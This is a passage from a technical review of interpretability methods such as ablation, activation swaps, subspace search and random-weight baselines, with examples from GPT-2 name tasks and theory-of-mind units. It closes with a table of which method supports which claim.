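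The clearest case comes from GPT-2 Small, which completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Earlier research had identified three main heads that supply the name and eight backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the intact model prefers "Mary" to "John" by 2.57 on its raw scale, and that disabling all three main heads reduces that preference by only 0.28. Disabling the main heads and backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

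Gong and colleagues also prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in every measurement of single components in the intact model. They therefore measure each component's effect twice, once in the intact model and once with the main components disabled, and look for growth. In the toy network, disabling B has no effect while A works but lowers performance by 50 points once A is disabled, so B's growth is 50. Disabling C lowers performance by 50 points either way, so its growth is 0. On GPT-2, this method ranked a real backup above another head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Researchers must already know the main components to use it, and nobody has an equally well-documented set for beliefs.

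It is still unclear how much of this is really backup. Ahmad and colleagues argue that most of it is opposition that exists all along. In four models that judge whether statements are true, they found units whose effect on the verdict changes in a straight line with the dose:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

A unit with a negative $\gamma_r$ works against the main signal in the intact model. When researchers weaken the signal, the unit opposes it less, which looks like repair although nothing has switched on. Of the 81 units they tested, 52 behaved like this and 16 reinforced the signal.

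Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) support part of this account in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*. In five of seven model families, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous one added, even with no component disabled. But weaker opposition doesn't explain all of the recovery. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), with ten heads disabled in GPT-2 XL, components outside the opposing group supplied 0.51 of the 0.97 that the model recovered. On either account, disabling a component often understates what it contributes.

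Jamaa and colleagues found that disabling the top 1% of theory-of-mind units had little effect. Those units may not matter, or other units may make up for their loss. Disabling larger groups would help show which explanation is right, as long as the control groups grow as well.

### Controls of the right size

Disabling an equal number of control units needn't disturb the model equally. If 1,000 selected units have activations of about 5 and 1,000 control units have activations of about 0.5, zeroing the selected units moves the model's internal vector ten times as far. The extra damage would then be weak evidence of what the selected units represent.

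A unit's variance also matters, especially with mean replacement, which hardly changes a unit that is always close to its average. Tsvilodub and colleagues chose control units with a t-value near zero. A unit can have a low t-value because it responds alike to both kinds of story, or because its activation varies so widely that it hides a real difference. Their controls could therefore have been more or less active than the selected units, so the comparison could overstate or understate the selected units' importance.

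In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) test a solution on image-recognition models. They calculate how disabling a block changes the model's internal vector, then apply the same change with its coordinates shuffled. If disabling a block adds (−3, 0, 1), the control might add (1, −3, 0). Both changes have the same length and enter at the same point, but only the first removes what the block computed. Since shuffling can put a large value in a coordinate where the model never has one, they also try randomly flipping the signs of the change's coordinates instead.

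In the smallest version of a model called MambaVision, the damage from the real and shuffled changes differed by at most about 0.04 percentage points, averaged over blocks. In another model, DeiT-Small, the real change did up to 4.2 points more damage, so the method can detect a block whose content matters. Testing MambaVision's blocks one at a time understated their combined effect. Removing all the blocks of one type did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects, far more than shuffled changes did.

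Researchers could run this control on theory-of-mind units with little extra work. It would test whether the selected units' content matters more than a disturbance of the same size in the same place, which is a better question than whether those units matter more than others.

### The best of many

Another way to exaggerate an effect is to choose a component and test it on the same stories. Suppose none of 1,920 heads has any real effect, but each measurement is off by about 2 percentage points at random. The largest apparent effect would typically be about 7 points, but that head's effect would average zero on new stories.

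Researchers should test components on different stories from the ones they used to find them. Li and Subramani did this, using 1,000 examples to find components and 200 others to test them. Ideally, the test stories should also come from different templates. Cutoffs should also be tested on new stories. Wu and colleagues chose the most damaging of 25 cutoffs, and this choice would have been safer if they had then tested it on stories they had not yet used.

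Testing many heads for significance causes a similar problem, since some useless ones will pass by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) retells a well-known example from brain imaging. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Some voxels appeared active in a standard analysis because it did not correct for the number of voxels tested.

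Kousar and Zia use Holm's correction, which is less strict than the Bonferroni correction. With four heads, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/4, the next below 0.05/3, and so on until one fails. If the p-values are 0.004, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.2, two heads are significant under Holm's correction but only one is under the Bonferroni correction.

### The place you find and the place you can edit

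If researchers have found where a model stores a fact, changing that place should be a good way to change the fact. Editing the model this way was a popular way to confirm a localization. For example, researchers would swap activations to find which layer carries the location of the Eiffel Tower, then rewrite some of that layer's weights so that the model names another city.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase and colleagues found that the layer where tracing located a fact did not predict which layer was best to edit. Edits could succeed in layers where the fact didn't seem to be stored. They point out that a successful edit doesn't show that the location was necessary or the best one available, or that edits work better where the localization is stronger.

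Makelov, Lange and Nanda later offered an explanation in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). They show that this kind of edit is roughly equivalent to an activation swap along a single direction, and that it can work by opening a new path through a layer that the model doesn't normally use for the fact. In the toy network, for example, one could rewrite C to output "Elm Avenue" whenever Alice comes up, which would correct a false-belief answer even though C never works out what anyone believes. Steering can likewise change an answer without acting on whatever the model normally uses to produce it.

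### A successful swap through an unused path

A swap test is harder to pass by accident because the swap has to produce a particular answer. But when researchers train a subspace to produce that answer, the subspace can do so through a path that the model doesn't use. Makelov and colleagues show this with a network of three hidden units that returns its input. The first and third units copy the input, and the second is always 0. The output is twice the second unit plus the third.

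| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input is 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input is 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input is 1, with unit 3 copied from the second run | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input is 1, with the direction "unit 1 plus unit 2" copied from the second run | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Both swaps produce the predicted 5, but only unit 3 carries the input to the output in ordinary runs. Unit 1 varies with the input but has no effect on the output. Changing unit 2 would change the output, but in ordinary runs its value is the same for every input. Swapping along a direction that combines units 1 and 2 uses the information in unit 1 to change unit 2, which then changes the output.

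They found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, on the sentences about Mary and John. A learned direction in one feed-forward block shifted the preference between the names by 47% of its original size, although swapping the whole block's activation had no such effect. When they removed the part of the direction that doesn't influence later layers, the shift fell to 13.5%. For a direction learned in the residual stream, the same removal reduced the shift only from 141% to 127.5%, and other experiments also supported that direction. So they don't reject the method, but consider the residual stream a safer place to use it.

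Geiger, whose team developed distributed alignment search, replied with Wu and other colleagues in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They point out that the suspicious swap changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, whereas swaps in their own work routinely score much higher, at around 85% in one study. They take this to mean that the search found nothing. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components may share a job, so one that reliably moves the preference halfway matters even if it rarely changes the answer by itself.

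The reply also shows that the test can reject a sound direction. In the toy network, applying the test to unit 3 leaves a direction that moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of to 5. Wu, Geiger and colleagues object to the word "illusion" and treat such directions as a normal part of how networks represent things. Their objection is a fair criticism of the test, but it doesn't help a researcher who wants to know what happens in an ordinary run.

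*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a form of the problem that is harder to dismiss, in which a direction combines two parts of a model that are both active in ordinary runs. Its example is a rule no competent model follows, that "the man next to the counter" takes "is" and "the woman next to the counter" takes "are". A model has one direction that distinguishes men from women and another that controls whether the verb is singular or plural. A learned direction halfway between them can make swapping the gender change the verb. The researchers found such false rules in real language models, for grammatical agreement and for adding two-digit numbers, using learned maps only slightly more flexible than the rotations in distributed alignment search.

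In the work on beliefs, Prakash and colleagues got the same pattern when they swapped whole vectors, which can't combine two directions in this way, so their main results are fairly safe from this problem. Steele and colleagues rely more on learned subspaces. They compared these with random subspaces, but they hadn't trained the random ones to produce the answer, so the control is weak. Their finding that a subspace trained on stated beliefs also works on inferred ones is better evidence. A stricter test would train a subspace on a rule the model surely doesn't follow, such as that the color of Anna's coat determines what she believes. If that worked as well, the original success would be weak evidence.

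Swapping in values from another run can put a model in a state it never reaches naturally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with activations that fill a circle of radius 1. If one run is at (1, 0) and another at (0, 1), taking the first coordinate from the first run and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is 41% farther from the center than any natural activation. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but not if it opens a path that the model doesn't normally use. They add a penalty during training for leaving the natural range. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes that the penalty reduces such departures in general without targeting the harmful ones.

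### Many explanations for one network

The results depend heavily on how much freedom the search has. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, a flexible enough map can match any network to any algorithm. They also got perfect swap scores on the Mary and John task from language models with random weights. These models had learned nothing, so the scores came from the map.

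But as training progressed, simpler maps were enough, so a simple map that works is still informative. Researchers mostly use linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) offers some support for that choice, reporting that nobody had yet found a pretrained language model that stores a causally important variable in a non-linear form. Linear maps rule out a great deal, but the false rules about gender and verbs show that they aren't completely safe.

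A more basic problem is that several explanations can fit the same network, even without a flexible map. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on simple logical functions so that they could check every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits reproduced a network's behavior, a single circuit had several interpretations, several algorithms passed the swap tests, and a single algorithm could match different subspaces of one network.

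"Exactly one of two people saw the move" means the same as "at least one did, but not both" and "Alice did and Bob didn't, or Bob did and Alice didn't". If a network keeps both facts available, a researcher could find support for either way of computing the answer. The only way to choose between two explanations is to find an intervention for which they predict different answers. For the divergence heads that Sahin and colleagues found, the intervention could be tested on a story in which Alice leaves and nobody moves the truck.

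An explanation can therefore be right about everything tested and still not be the only one that is. Each intervention does rule out some explanations, and a prediction as specific as "beer" in the lookback experiments rules out many.

### Testing a network that knows nothing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes running the same analysis on a network with the same architecture but random weights, which checks for several of these problems at once. Such a network has no theory of mind, so anything the analysis finds there comes from the method, the stories or the architecture. In one demonstration, activations from a random network correlated with whether a film review was positive, and a probe could use them to predict this better than chance. This is possible because different words produce different activations even in an untrained network.

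To test a belief localizer, researchers could randomize the model's weights 19 times and measure how well the selected units distinguish new belief stories from new photograph stories. If the trained model did better than all 19 random networks, the result would be significant at the 0.05 level. We suspect the random networks would do quite well, since the photograph stories are full of cameras and maps.

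Comparing a trained model with a randomly initialized one is much less useful for ablation, because a random network already answers at chance and disabling its units can't lower the score. Copies of the model saved before it learned to answer belief questions would be a better comparison, because they can already read the stories. The paper that proposed the random-network check also calls it a low bar. A trained model that passes it has learned something relevant to the stories, but that could be how to copy street names rather than how to track beliefs.

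### Which method supports which claim

The table assumes that researchers use new stories, suitable controls and a correction for multiple tests.

| Method | Claim it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Localizer contrast | The component responds more to beliefs than to the controls | Whether it carries a belief, and whether the model needs it |
| Linear probe | Information about the belief is present and easy to read | Whether the model uses the information |
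| Ranking weights by sensitivity | Small changes to these weights affect answers about beliefs | What the weights do, and which other abilities need them |
| Steering or editing | Changing the model here can change its answer | Whether the model normally relies on this place |
| Disabling one component | The model needs it, if the score falls more than with a disturbance of the same size | Whether it is irrelevant, if the score doesn't fall; whether it is specific to beliefs |
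| Disabling several components together | The model needs the group, even if its members can replace one another | Which member does the work in an ordinary run |
| Disabling components and testing several abilities | The component matters more for beliefs than for the other abilities tested | Whether it is a separate module, even after a double dissociation |
| Swapping a whole vector | The vector carries information that determines the answer | Which part carries it, and whether it concerns beliefs or something that coincides with them, such as order |
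| Swapping a learned subspace | A few directions are enough to change the answer as predicted | Whether the model uses those directions, unless they transfer to new tasks and a false rule fails the same test |
| Repeating any of these with other stories, models and training runs | The finding is general | Whether another explanation fits equally well |
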